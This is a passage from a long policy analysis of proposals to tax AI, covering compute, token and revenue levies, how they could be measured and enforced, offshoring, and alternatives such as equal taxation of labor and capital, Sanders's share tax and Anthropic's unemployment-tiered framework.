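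Michel points out that a 100% tax on AI spending would not cover the federal deficit, even if nobody changed their behavior in response. But the corporate income tax would also fail this harder test, because all federal taxes other than individual income and payroll taxes together raise only about $800 billion, or 15% of federal tax revenue.

Each person would receive more if the money went only to people who lose their jobs. In the extreme scenario for 2030, unemployment is about eight percentage points higher than without AI, or roughly 14 million more people out of work. Dividing $133 billion among them would give each about $9,500 a year, which is nearer the low end of the earlier Yale study's range of $5,500 to $42,400 a person. The tax base would presumably also be larger in that scenario, since companies would be using far more AI.

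A tax on chip purchases might also raise less over time, even as AI use grows. Suppose companies own $1 trillion of chips, which lose 30% of their value each year. To own 50% more next year, they would buy $800 billion worth, and a 10% tax would raise $80 billion. If they then stopped expanding, they would buy only $450 billion worth a year to replace the lost value, and the tax would raise $45 billion. A yearly tax on all the chips a company owns would avoid this drop, because it doesn't depend on how many are new.

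Gordon and Patel's larger worry is that a narrow tax on AI creates a "fiscal illusion", in which Congress believes it has dealt with a problem that only broader taxes on capital income could solve. By these figures, that worry is reasonable if the tax is meant to fund a basic income or reduce the national debt, but less so if it is meant to fund retraining or longer unemployment benefits.

### The 3% levy

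The most commonly mentioned rate is 3%, which Dario Amodei apparently suggested in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (May 28, 2025). He warned there that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. Osmonbekov quotes him as suggesting that the money be "redistributed in some way". Amodei was talking about sharing the gains, and the levy suits that purpose better than slowing automation. If AI companies passed the full tax on to customers, use would fall by 1.5% with an elasticity of 0.5 and by about 6% with an elasticity of 2.

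In *Tax the Bots*, Yang gives the same levy both purposes, saying that it could raise billions very quickly and that taxing AI would help preserve millions of jobs. The first claim is plausible, since every $100 billion of revenue from AI models would yield $3 billion. The second is very hard to believe at a 3% rate, which would add $15 to the $500 that a company spends to replace its clerk.

A 3% levy also wouldn't pay for the universal basic income that Yang wants. In the extreme scenario, the US economy is about $11 trillion larger in 2030 than it would be without AI. Even if AI companies collected all of that as revenue, the levy would bring in $330 billion, enough for about $100 a month for each adult.

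The sponsors of the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which starts at the same rate for revenue, also claim both effects. Rep. Greg Casar's office says the tax would fund jobs and help cancel out the tax break companies get when they automate a job. An employer pays $3,060 in payroll tax on a clerk's $40,000 salary, at a rate of 7.65%. A tax on $500 of software would have to exceed 600% to cancel that out.

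The bill partly addresses this trade-off because its rates rise with unemployment. While most people have work, the tax is low and mainly raises money. If unemployment rises, the higher rate slows AI more, just when more people need help. But unemployment also rises in ordinary recessions, and raising the tax then would make a useful technology more expensive even though AI hadn't caused the job losses.

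Amodei no longer ties the money to tokens in particular. In June 2026 he called for a universal basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for labor, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026). Taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax would pay for it. He also proposed incentives for employers to keep their workers, which separates raising money from slowing automation, the two purposes that Yang and Casar combine.

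### A "little bit of money"

Korinek may doubt that the tax would raise much, judging by the unsourced quote in Economic Forces. The quote may come from the Journal article, since Albrecht says early in the post that he will keep returning to that article for quotes. But he credits the Journal by name for other remarks and not for this one, and the PYMNTS and Moneywise accounts of the article don't include it.

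The figures above are compatible with Korinek's remark if he was thinking of a basic income, but less so if he meant help for people who lose their jobs. It is unclear which he had in mind, because the quote doesn't include the question he was answering.

### Did Korinek change his mind?

Korinek and Lockwood warned against a compute tax in January, but in May Korinek remarked on the two purposes of such a tax. This difference has two possible readings.

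On the first reading, Korinek was answering different questions. The technical paper was about revenue, and Korinek and Lockwood (2026) set steering aside in its opening footnote. The same footnote is in the Brookings version, dated December 30, 2025, so they didn't add it after the debate took off. In the NBER version, they give compute and token taxes a single sentence in their passage on steering. Korinek could have believed in January that a compute tax was a poor way to raise money but a possible way to slow automation, and not have been writing about slowing it.

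Someone can also describe what a tax could do without recommending it, just as a doctor can explain that a drug lowers blood pressure without prescribing it.

The second reading is that the two statements conflict. The steel comparison in the January article is partly about revenue, but it is also an objection that the tax would slow productivity growth. By May, slower growth had become one of the tax's purposes. Both statements can be right if growth is disruptive enough, but the January article called the tax self-defeating without including that condition.

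Korinek's two lines of advice also conflict over who should pay, so no single version of the tax follows both. Korinek and Lockwood would exempt businesses, but businesses are where automation happens. The tax would fall on a student who uses a chatbot but not on an accounting firm that might use AI to replace a bookkeeper. With the exemption, the tax would share some of the gains but hardly slow automation. Removing the exemption would slow automation, but the objection about production efficiency would then apply.

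Timing may resolve part of this. Korinek and Lockwood list steering as preparation before Stage 1 and compute taxes as a Stage 2 policy. In that framework, one tax could serve both purposes, though perhaps decades apart. The two purposes overlap only if the government can't raise enough from consumption taxes. That is arguably already true of the United States, so the January article's warning was stronger than the technical paper supports.

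The first reading fits what Korinek has written about slowing automation. It fits less well with the other purpose, sharing the gains, because that requires revenue, which was the subject of the January advice. A change of emphasis seems more likely than a reversal.

The accounts of Korinek's May interview leave unclear whether he wanted the tax soon or only in Stage 2, and whether he attached any conditions. If the undated quote comes from the same interview, he named raising money as a purpose of the tax while doubting that it would raise much, and slowing automation would be the stronger of his two reasons for it. If he said it earlier, he may have become more optimistic about the revenue by May.

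## Could a compute tax be measured and collected?

A compute tax can raise money or slow automation only if the tax authority can measure compute. A bill that Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced in September 2026 shows how that measurement can go wrong. *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly's Labor-Focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the bill would tax AI and digital advertising at the largest technology companies to fund worker programs and higher unemployment benefits. Leahey (2026) points out that the bill taxes "computational processing" but defines a unit of it as 10 kilobytes, which is a measure of data rather than computation.

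Kilobytes measure the amount of data, not the work done to process it. Ten kilobytes hold roughly 2,500 tokens of English text. A model with 10 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) does about 50 trillion arithmetic operations to read that text. A model that uses a trillion parameters does 100 times as many, but by Kelly's definition both have done one unit of processing.

One article in the Tax Foundation's *Should We Tax Artificial Intelligence?* draws lessons for token and compute taxes from the "bit tax", a charge on data sent over the internet that was proposed in the 1990s. The bit tax had much the same flaw, because sending a home video would have incurred far more tax than making a million-dollar bank transfer.

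### Six things to count

| Unit | What the authority would see | Who would report it | How a company could pay less and automate just as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | Invoices, customs records, the machines themselves | Owner | Buy fewer, faster chips, or rent them abroad |
| Chip-hours | Logs of when chips run | Data center operator or cloud provider | Use faster chips |
| Arithmetic operations | Counters on the chips, or an estimate from chip type and running time | Data center operator or cloud provider | Use models that need fewer operations |
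| Electricity | The meter | Utility | Use more efficient chips and cooling, or generate power on site |
| Tokens | Usage and billing logs | AI company | Fit more text into each token, or run models in-house |
| Sales revenue | Invoices and accounts | AI company | Bundle AI with other software, or sell it cheaply to an affiliate |

Physical things are the easiest to check. Local governments in Virginia already tax the computer equipment in data centers as property, so assessors have records of what operators own. Faivre and Cen report that the state's lawmakers also approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use, and that utilities already collect the figures such a tax needs. In Ohio, large data centers must pay for at least 85% of the electrical capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. A tax on reserved capacity could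 rely on the same contracts.

A tax on physical units of compute tracks automation less closely as technology improves. Suppose an insurer uses AI to settle a million claims a year. If new chips do twice the work for the same power, the insurer's bill under a tax per chip-hour or per kilowatt-hour falls by half, even though it hasn't rehired any workers. If a new model needs half as many operations, a tax on operations also falls by half. A tax on the value of chips is somewhat less affected, because faster chips usually cost more. But a company like Google, which designs chips for its own data centers, has no purchase price to report for them.

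Tokens are closer to the finished work, but the AI company decides how to cut text into them, and the same sentence can yield different numbers of tokens in different models and languages. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the center-right think tank American Action Forum, asks in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) how anyone could identify one token when companies can divide and rearrange data endlessly. If the insurer's claims take a billion tokens and the AI company fits 25% more text into each, the count drops to 800 million. A tax in cents per token then raises 20% less, while a tax set as a percentage of the price raises the same amount if the insurer's bill doesn't change.

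Companies already record revenue for their accounts. AI companies also track usage so they can bill their largest customers, as Casar wrote in The American Prospect. The weak point of taxing AI revenue is deciding which revenue comes from AI. A software company that sells a $40 office package with an AI assistant could attribute $20 of the price to AI and owe 60 cents under a 3% tax, or attribute $2 and owe 6 cents.

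Casar's bill, now before the U.S. Congress, guards against this by counting sales to related companies and by taxing either revenue or the fair market value of the tokens a company processes, whichever produces the higher tax. The comparison should work well for AI that companies also sell separately, since the list price gives a fair value. For a free chatbot that runs only inside one company's app, somebody would have to estimate what its tokens are worth.

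Revenue is also a poor measure of a company's ability to pay, as the Cato Institute (2026) argues in criticizing Senator Wyden's proposed gross receipts tax on data centers. A 3% tax on $100 million of revenue takes 10% of the profit from an operator that makes $30 million in profit and 60% from one that makes $5 million. This is a serious drawback if the aim is to share AI's gains. It matters less if the aim is to slow automation, because workers lose their jobs to automation whether or not the data center is profitable.

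### Where AI ends and other computing begins

A data center operator may rent machines to hundreds of customers without knowing what they run on them. Even if the operator knew, some uses would still be hard to classify. Faivre and Cen ask whether the electricity used to produce a search engine's results is AI-related, since the results indirectly generate data for training AI models.

Representative Salinas's electricity tax avoids this problem by covering every data center with more than one megawatt of capacity, including those that store bank records or stream films. Tax authorities would only have to enforce the threshold. At a cent per kilowatt-hour, a 1.2-megawatt data center running at full power all year would owe about $105,000, while two 0.6-megawatt centers would owe nothing unless the law counted them together. A company is unlikely to split a 100-megawatt AI site into a hundred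 buildings to avoid the tax, so the threshold would mostly spare small operators.

Casar's bill instead defines the tax by type of model and covers only large, general-purpose ones. A company could try to avoid the tax by replacing such a model with several small, specialized ones. Sen. Bernie Sanders' *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would tax AI companies in shares, would first require some companies to separate their AI business from their other businesses. Separate accounts would make the taxable part easier to see, but it is hard to say which parts of a search engine that answers questions with AI belong to the AI business.

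Exemptions would also be hard to enforce. Casar's bill exempts some research and nonprofit uses, so a company might keep calling a customer service system a research trial to avoid the tax. An exemption for training would be even harder to enforce. In part of modern training, a model produces millions of practice answers and receives a score for each. In a log of tokens, this looks almost the same as serving customers.

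Korinek and Lockwood want to tax only final consumers, to avoid distorting production, so the line between businesses and households may be the most important one to draw. This is mostly routine in the roughly 170 countries with a value-added tax, because registered businesses there already claim back the tax on their purchases. The United States has no value-added tax and would have to rely on something like the certificates that businesses show to avoid state sales tax. A freelance translator who uses one chatbot subscription for work all day and to plan vacations in the evening could probably get a certificate, which would exempt the personal use too.

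Tom Steyer's campaign wanted the opposite exemption. A spokesperson told Bloomberg Tax that the token tax would apply to "large-scale corporate AI use — not consumers", Bloomberg Government reports. Workers might then use personal subscriptions at the office to avoid the tax. But a 5% tax on a $20 monthly subscription is only $1 a month, and collecting it would cost more than it raised. The tax authority could concentrate on large commercial accounts, since the insurer can't settle a million claims through its employees' personal accounts.

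### Checking the token count

*Position*, by the Oxford engineers Lucas Irwin, Tung-Yu Wu and Fazl Barez, gives the most detailed plan for enforcement. They would tax AI where customers use it, at a percentage of the price, and exempt business use and smaller AI companies. They worry that an AI company could report fewer tokens than it processed. It might split the same text into fewer tokens, leave out the hidden tokens a model produces while reasoning, or secretly substitute a cheaper model for the one it reports.

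Irwin, Wu and Barez would make the cloud provider that runs a model responsible for checking the company's reported tokens against independent logs, without examining the model itself. If that failed, the company would pay tax based on the average number of tokens that similar models use per run. If that failed too, outside auditors would see how the model generated its output. Companies would resist such an audit to protect their trade secrets, so the three engineers would use it only as a last resort.

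Suppose the norm for a certain model is 800 tokens per answer, the price is $10 per million tokens and the tax is 5%. A company that reports a billion answers averaging 300 tokens would owe $150,000. If the authority finds that average implausibly low and charges the norm instead, the bill rises to $400,000. But if the true average was 2,000 tokens, the company should have paid $1 million, and it would have had an incentive to report exactly 800. The norm sets a minimum, but the authority still can't tell how many tokens the company used. It would also have to update the norm constantly, because the same model might use a few hundred tokens to answer a question and hundreds of thousands to write a program.

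Irwin, Wu and Barez borrow the idea from Norway, which taxes oil using official norm prices so that an oil company can't lower its tax by selling crude cheaply to its own subsidiary. The comparison works better for pricing tokens than for counting them, because barrels are easier to count than tokens. Crude has a market price, and an AI company that sells tokens to an affiliate is in a similar situation.

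Much of this plan does not exist yet. AI companies have billing records, and cloud providers already record how much computing their customers use and whether it is for training or for running models. But Irwin, Wu and Barez say the outside check and the norm are both unsolved problems, so for now an authority would have to go straight to the inside audit. For the outside check, they suggest research on hiding statistical patterns called watermarks in a model's output, estimating the number of hidden reasoning tokens from the questions and answers alone, and having a sealed-off part of the chip certify the count. All three methods build on earlier research, but none can yet guarantee a token count for a tax authority. Irwin gave an INET Oxford seminar in October 2026, *Token taxes as a mechanism for reducing AI-driven power concentration*, and its abstract still lists many technical, economic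 and legal questions as unanswered.

The plan also works best when the cloud provider is independent of the AI company. Google, for example, develops models, owns the chips and runs the cloud. Irwin, Wu and Barez would give such a company the same duties, but it would then be checking itself.

Ordinary auditors could probably do more than the plan assumes. A percentage tax is based on what customers paid, which auditors can check against the customers' bills. If a company charges an insurer for a billion tokens but reports half as many, the insurer has a bill showing the full amount. Token audits matter more when the tax is set in cents per token, or when there is no bill, as with a free chatbot.

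A tax on arithmetic operations would be simpler in this respect, and Irwin, Wu and Barez concede that it may be easier to audit. The EU's AI Act and a 2023 executive order by President Biden, since revoked, both set thresholds for the number of operations used in training. But operations don't have to be measured as accurately for a threshold as for a tax, because an estimate that is 20% too low rarely puts a model on the wrong side of a threshold but always cuts the tax by 20%.

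They still prefer a token tax overall, because a tax on operations would raise less money as models become more efficient. They are less worried about companies fitting more text into each token, which they welcome as a way to save energy. But that would reduce revenue from a token tax in the same way. They are open to combining the two taxes, since operations are easier to check and tokens show where customers use the AI.

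### When the computing moves abroad

Michel warns that tax rates near 100% would shift AI development offshore. At lower rates, the effect depends on the cost of moving. If an AI company rents $100 million of computing a year in Virginia and the same computing costs 6% more abroad, a 5% tax wouldn't justify moving, but a 10% tax would, because the company would save $4 million a year.

Distance is only a small obstacle to moving compute abroad. A message can cross the Atlantic and return in about a tenth of a second, which a chatbot user would hardly notice, and training can take place almost anywhere with enough power. Existing data centers can't move, so a tax would mostly affect where companies build new ones. But AI chips lose value so quickly that companies replace them every few years, and each time they can choose whether to put the new chips somewhere else.

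Analysts quoted by Leddy disagree about how readily data center investment would move abroad. Three Tax Foundation writers warn that the Warner and Wyden proposals could drive investment overseas, because neither covers data centers outside the United States. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute also fears losing data centers to other countries if governments block them, but he predicts that companies will build them to meet American demand even without the current subsidies. If he is right, a tax no larger than those subsidies probably wouldn't drive many away.

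Moving to another state is easier than moving to another country, and states mostly compete to offer lower taxes. Many state sales tax exemptions for data centers cover electricity as well as equipment, according to the AI Now Institute's *Tax, Subsidies, and Incentives*. The institute wants local governments to tax all the electricity data centers use, at a higher rate during heat waves and other emergencies. The Tax Foundation reports that Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio has proposed a 100% federal tax on state and local incentives for large AI data centers. This would leave states little reason to offer the incentives.

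A tax charged where customers use AI doesn't depend on where the servers are:

| Situation | Tax on US data centers | Tax on AI use in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| US customer, US servers | Collected | Collected |
| The AI company moves its servers to Canada | Lost | Collected |
| French customer, US servers | Collected | Not owed, though France could tax the sale |
| US customer, foreign AI company with foreign servers | Lost | Collected if the company registers or the customer reports |
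| US company runs a free model on its own US machines | Collected if the law covers private servers | Lost, because nobody sells anything |
| US company runs a free model on rented foreign machines | Lost | Lost, unless the law also taxes the rent |

Governments already collect taxes of the second kind. Chicago has for about a decade taxed businesses and households that use cloud software in the city, wherever the servers are. The European Union makes foreign companies charge value-added tax on digital services they sell to European consumers, while European businesses generally report the tax on their own purchases from abroad. Similar rules would keep a tax on AI use from favoring foreign providers, at least when the provider is large and has a reputation to protect, or the customer is a business that tax authorities can audit. A small foreign provider with no American office could ignore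 the tax, and few households would report it themselves.

Taxes on digital services also show how few companies a government may need to deal with. Britain has charged large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces 2% of their revenue from British users since 2020. In the first year it collected £358 million from 18 groups of companies.

The greater threat to such taxes has been political. Irwin, Wu and Barez point out that the United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed American digital companies. Canada dropped its tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. They suggest that groups of countries, such as the EU, adopt a token tax together. The United States faces less risk of such retaliation because most of the AI companies it would tax are American.

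### When nobody sells the tokens

A token tax is hardest to apply to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. If the insurer uses one on its own machines to settle claims, there is no sale, no bill and no cloud provider to keep records. Irwin, Wu and Barez regard companies that do this as a core problem for their plan.

At a low tax rate, most companies wouldn't bother to run their own open-weight models to avoid a token tax. An insurer that spends $1 million a year on tokens would save $50,000 by avoiding a 5% tax, which is less than the pay of one engineer to run the system. At 50%, it would save $500,000. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading commercial ones, but settling routine claims doesn't require the best model. A token tax high enough to slow automation noticeably would therefore also give companies the most reason to avoid it.

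Rep. Greg Casar's bill is meant to close this gap. According to his office, a company that deploys an open-weight model would pay the tax itself if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. The authority would therefore have to judge the company's motives. If the insurer installed the model and then didn't replace 20 clerks who retired, it could say that it adopted AI to settle claims faster and left the jobs unfilled because business was slow.

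Irwin, Wu and Barez instead propose research on an international registry of advanced chips and on ways for the chips to report how companies use them. A tax on owning chips could use the same registry. That tax would cover the insurer's private machines whatever model they ran, but it would fall equally on a laboratory or film studio with the same chips. Neither tax would cover a model small enough to run on an ordinary office computer.

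## Which other policies could share the gains or protect jobs?

Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, suggested to the Journal that correcting an imbalance in the existing tax code could do more than a new tax on computing. According to PYMNTS, he pointed out that a company that replaces workers with machines pays less tax overall, including payroll tax, than one that employs the same number of people.

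### How much more the government taxes workers

Restrepo, the Yale economist who objected to a compute tax in the Journal, measured the imbalance with Acemoglu and Manera in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020). They estimated effective tax rates, the share of a worker's compensation or a machine's return that goes to taxes after all deductions.

To estimate the tax rate on labor, they added the 15.3% payroll tax to an average income tax of about 10% for people outside the top 5% of earners. They also adjusted for benefits such as health insurance, which workers value at less than their cost. This gave a rate of 25.5%, which rises to 33.5% if it includes the safety-net benefits people lose when they take a job.

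The estimated tax rate on machines includes the taxes companies actually paid and what shareholders and lenders owe, minus the value of write-offs and interest deductions. The rate on software and equipment fell from about 20% in 2000 to 10% in the 2010s, and to 5% after the 2017 tax law.

That law let companies deduct the full price of a machine in the year they bought it. With a 21% corporate tax, deducting a $100,000 machine cuts a company's tax bill by $21,000, so the company puts in $79,000. The government covers 21% of the price and later takes 21% of what the machine earns, so the company earns the same percentage return on its own money as it would with no corporate tax. Only taxes on shareholders and lenders still reduce the return.

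The write-off shrank after 2023, but Congress restored it permanently in 2025, according to MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026). The article repeats the 2020 rates without updating them. Still, 5% is close to the Congressional Budget Office's figure of about 6% for equipment.

### A cashier or a self-checkout machine

Suppose a supermarket can hire a cashier or install self-checkout machines that do the same work. The cashier will take the job for $30,000 a year after tax. The machines cost $200,000, lose 15% of that in value each year, and have to earn investors 4% after tax.

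| Tax rates | Cashier's yearly cost | Machines' yearly cost | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No taxes | $30,000 | $38,000 | Cashier |
| 25.5% on labor, 5% on machines | $40,268 | $38,421 | Machines |
| 25.5% on both | $40,268 | $40,738 | Cashier |
| 20% on labor, 5% on machines | $37,500 | $38,421 | Cashier |

At today's tax rates, the supermarket buys the machines, even though without taxes they would cost $8,000 a year more than the cashier. If labor and machines were taxed at equal rates, it would choose the cashier instead, without any new tax.

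Closing the gap brings in money if Congress raises the rate on machines, but loses money if it cuts the rate on labor, because the cut also covers people whose jobs were safe. Suppose the supermarket has 19 other employees with the same take-home pay as the cashier. Cutting the labor rate from 25.5% to 20% loses about $52,600 a year on them and gains about $7,100 from the cashier, so saving the one job costs about $45,500 a year.

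Acemoglu and colleagues get a similar figure for the whole economy. Starting from the tax system of 2000, they estimate that cutting the labor tax rate to about 21% would have cost $46,000 in revenue per additional job. The capital tax cuts that Congress passed up to the mid-2010s cost about $163,000 per job, partly because they encouraged automation.

Together, the two changes can also leave total revenue unchanged. In their model, the best rates for doing so are about 18% on labor and 27% on capital. Moving from the 2010s rates to these would raise employment by 4% but labor's share of income by less than one percentage point, so Brynjolfsson's idea would do more to protect jobs than to share AI's gains.

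### Is the tax code really biased?

Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, argues that letting companies deduct a machine's full cost at once doesn't favor machines over workers, because companies also deduct wages in full. *What Federal Tax Policy Can Do About AI*, from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, compares a $500,000 machine that a company deducts at once with $500,000 of wages that it deducts over ten years. But the company also pays those wages over ten years, so in both cases it takes the deduction when it pays the expense. Muresianu is right about this part of the tax code. The tax bias against the supermarket's cashier comes mainly from payroll and income taxes, which have no equivalent for machines.

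Korinek and Lockwood would not tax the normal return on machines, so they would not raise the capital tax rate to 27%. They differ from Acemoglu and colleagues largely over how much less people save when taxes reduce their returns. Acemoglu and colleagues assume a moderate drop, based partly on studies of wealth taxes in Denmark, the Netherlands and Catalonia over four to eight years. If savers insist on a fixed return in the long run, as Korinek argues, a high capital tax rate does much more damage.

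Zwick (2020), in *Comments on “Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?”*, left open how much weight tax policy should give automation relative to its other goals.

Equal rates would also do little to stop companies from replacing workers with the cheapest AI. The company that replaced its $40,000 clerk with $500 of computing would do so even if the government stopped taxing the clerk's pay. Because AI chips lose value so fast, the tax on their return is a small part of their cost. A $30,000 chip that loses 30% of its value a year and has to earn 4% after tax costs $10,263 a year if the return is taxed at 5%. Raising that tax to 25.5% increases the yearly cost to $10,611, or by only 3.4%.

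If Congress won't change the rates on labor and capital, Acemoglu and colleagues favor an automation tax of about 10%, so that companies automate a task only when doing so cuts its cost by more than that. They estimate that employment would rise by 1.1% and output would barely change. A compute tax is a poor substitute because it also raises costs where machines are far better than people. When the government in their model can also adjust capital taxes, the best policy is to lower them slightly and tax automation more. But to apply an automation tax, a tax authority would have to know what each automated task would have cost with a worker.

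Choi and Connell (2026), in *AI Deceleration or Acceleration by Taxation*, combine equal treatment of capital and labor with a rule that taxes automation when real wages fall and subsidizes it when they rise. They find that any fixed tax causes large losses if it rests on a wrong guess about whether AI mostly replaces workers or helps them. Their rule would suit a chip shortage like the one Korinek and Suh describe, since wages in that scenario first fall and then recover.

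But the effect of a rule tied to wages depends on which wage it follows. In the extreme scenario for 2030, AI raises the average wage but lowers office workers' pay, so a rule that followed the average could subsidize the automation of office work.

### A tax that companies pay in shares

Changing tax rates does little about the profits that go to AI's owners. Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. In *Sharing the Algorithm*, law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz instead propose that AI companies pay a one-time tax in their own stock. The public would then own part of a company before it made a profit, and would share in whatever it earned around the world.

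A company with 100 million shares would hand over half its ownership by issuing another 100 million to a public fund. The company would lose no cash, but each existing shareholder's stake would be halved. Bearer-Friend and Polcz see the transfer partly as compensation for people whose writing, art and data the companies used without permission, and for workers whom AI replaces.

Coy reports in *Everyone Wants to Tax A.I. The Big Disagreement* that Senator Bernie Sanders took up the idea after seeing an article about it. His June 2026 bill would take 50% of the stock of companies with more than $200 million in yearly AI revenue. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) describes the bill as a much stronger version of the stakes that members of the Trump administration were already discussing.

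Senator Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% annual dividend from the fund would pay everyone in the country more than $1,000. That is about $350 billion a year, well over twice what a 10% tax on AI spending might raise. But many of the companies in the fund pay little or nothing in dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares to pay its own. If it sold 5% of its shares every year, its stake would fall from 50% to about 30% after ten years.

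The tax would not make AI more expensive to use, so by itself it wouldn't slow automation. The president would nominate the fund's seven commissioners from a bipartisan list, and Sanders wants them to vote its shares against decisions that hurt the public. He says Americans must be able to slow AI down. But doing so would probably lower the value of the fund's shares and shrink the dividend. Coy quotes Bearer-Friend and Polcz's op-ed *Let the Public Share in the Rewards of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which they acknowledge that the tax "aligns the Treasury with investors". He asks how the fund should vote when investors and the public want different things.

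### Buying the shares instead

Korinek and Lockwood make a more cautious case for public ownership, as insurance. They suggest that governments use tax revenue to buy stakes in AI companies before labor loses much of its importance. Suppose labor taxes raise $100 if AI stalls and $80 if it replaces many workers, while the government's shares pay $5 in the first case and $25 in the second. The government then has $105 either way.

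However, if investors already expect AI to succeed, a fund that buys shares at the market price will pay a lot for them, and the public will do unusually well only if AI beats those expectations. The fund moves money from rich to poor only if the taxes that finance it fall on the rich. Korinek and Lockwood also mention giving people shares directly, which they call Universal Basic Capital, and voluntary promises by AI companies to share exceptional profits.

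Their argument doesn't extend easily to Sanders's bill, which resembles the one-time wealth levy they rejected over fears of expropriation. His bill also appears to cover companies that pass $200 million later, in which case someone who buys a tenth of an AI start-up would expect to own only a twentieth if it succeeds. Critics told The Center Square that the bill would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive them offshore. Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that AI is probably lucrative enough to keep attracting investment, though they admit that any prediction is speculative. Their reply is more plausible for a 5% stake than for a 50% stake.

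They also expect lawsuits claiming that the tax takes property without compensation. If the courts agreed, the government would have to pay for the shares, which Sanders estimates would cost $7 trillion. They respond in LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* that in 1929 the Supreme Court allowed Maryland to collect a tax in oyster shells. That precedent supports collecting a tax in something other than money, but it doesn't settle whether Congress can take half of a company.

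In Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute objects that the government can't neutrally regulate companies it partly owns. He says it also buys from them, investigates them and can prosecute them. Bearer-Friend and Polcz think corruption is less of a risk when the public holds small stakes across a whole industry than when officials pick particular companies. Sanders's fund would cover the industry, but its stakes would be large.

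### Anthropic's plan for rising unemployment

In June 2026 Anthropic published a set of proposals that grow stronger as unemployment rises. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) has three tiers:

| Unemployment | Support for people | Slowing job losses | Taxes on AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for all, wage insurance, training | Tax credits for companies that keep and retrain staff | None |
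| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, help for those who have used them up | Rules and incentives to manage the pace at every company | None |
| Above historical peaks | Lasting income support, perhaps a basic income or public funds | Nothing specific added | Levies on tokens, compute or revenue are one candidate |

The investment accounts would build on the accounts the federal government already provides for newborns, and could hold shares in AI companies. Wage insurance would temporarily cover part of the drop in pay when, for example, a worker loses a $60,000 job and takes one at $45,000. Anthropic cites US evidence that wage insurance gets more people back to work and pays for itself, though Canadian and German studies are less encouraging. Anthropic also warns that the tax credits for keeping staff could prop up unproductive companies.

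If unemployment reached around 10%, Anthropic would support government measures to manage the pace of job displacement, as long as they applied to every company. It argues that a company that slowed down alone would lose customers to its competitors. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reason similarly about layoffs.

Anthropic lists the levies only as possible sources of revenue in the worst case, along with higher capital gains taxes and broad consumption taxes, and says it isn't ready to advocate any of them. The framework therefore separates Korinek's two purposes of slowing automation and raising revenue. The government would slow job losses in the second tier and look for new tax revenue in the third.

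Korinek was working for Anthropic when the framework came out. The framework cites his papers with Suh, Stiglitz and Lockwood but doesn't describe any role he had in it.

The tiers' main weakness is that they rely on unemployment. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, unemployment is 11.9%, which is lower than the US rate in April 2020 (nearly 15%) or 1933 (about 25%). The government might therefore never reach the third tier even in that scenario, although nearly all of the gains would go to the owners of capital. In their substantial scenario, labor's share of income falls while unemployment stays below 5%, and the investment accounts would be the main way to share the gains. Anthropic also advises governments to watch wages and labor's share, but it sets no thresholds for them.

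### How the options compare

Replacing the 25.5% labor tax with a broad consumption tax would help the cashier only if the new rate were low enough. At 34.2%, the cashier would need $40,268 to buy $30,000 worth of goods, so the job would cost the supermarket the same as it does now. But because retirees and owners of capital would also pay the consumption tax, the government could raise the same money at a lower rate. At 25%, employing the cashier would cost the supermarket $37,500, and the cashier would get the job.

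| Option | Does it share AI's gains? | Does it slow or redirect automation? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute tax | Modestly: $116–133 billion a year from 10% of AI spending | Slightly at low rates | Also raises the cost of computing that replaces nobody |
| Equal taxes on labor and machines | Very little | Yes, where machines barely save money | Loses revenue unless capital taxes rise |
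| Choi and Connell's wage rule | Very little | Yes, while wages fall | Average wages can hide large losses |
| Sanders's share tax | Yes: about $350 billion a year at first | Only if the fund votes for it | Lawsuits, lower investment, conflicts of interest |
| Public fund that buys shares | Yes, if AI beats investors' expectations | No | Needs money up front |
| Anthropic's framework | Mostly through investment accounts, until unemployment is extreme | Mainly from about 10% unemployment | Could miss gains that arrive without mass unemployment |
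| Broad consumption tax | Yes, when owners spend | Slightly, if it replaces taxes on labor | Misses fortunes that owners keep reinvesting |
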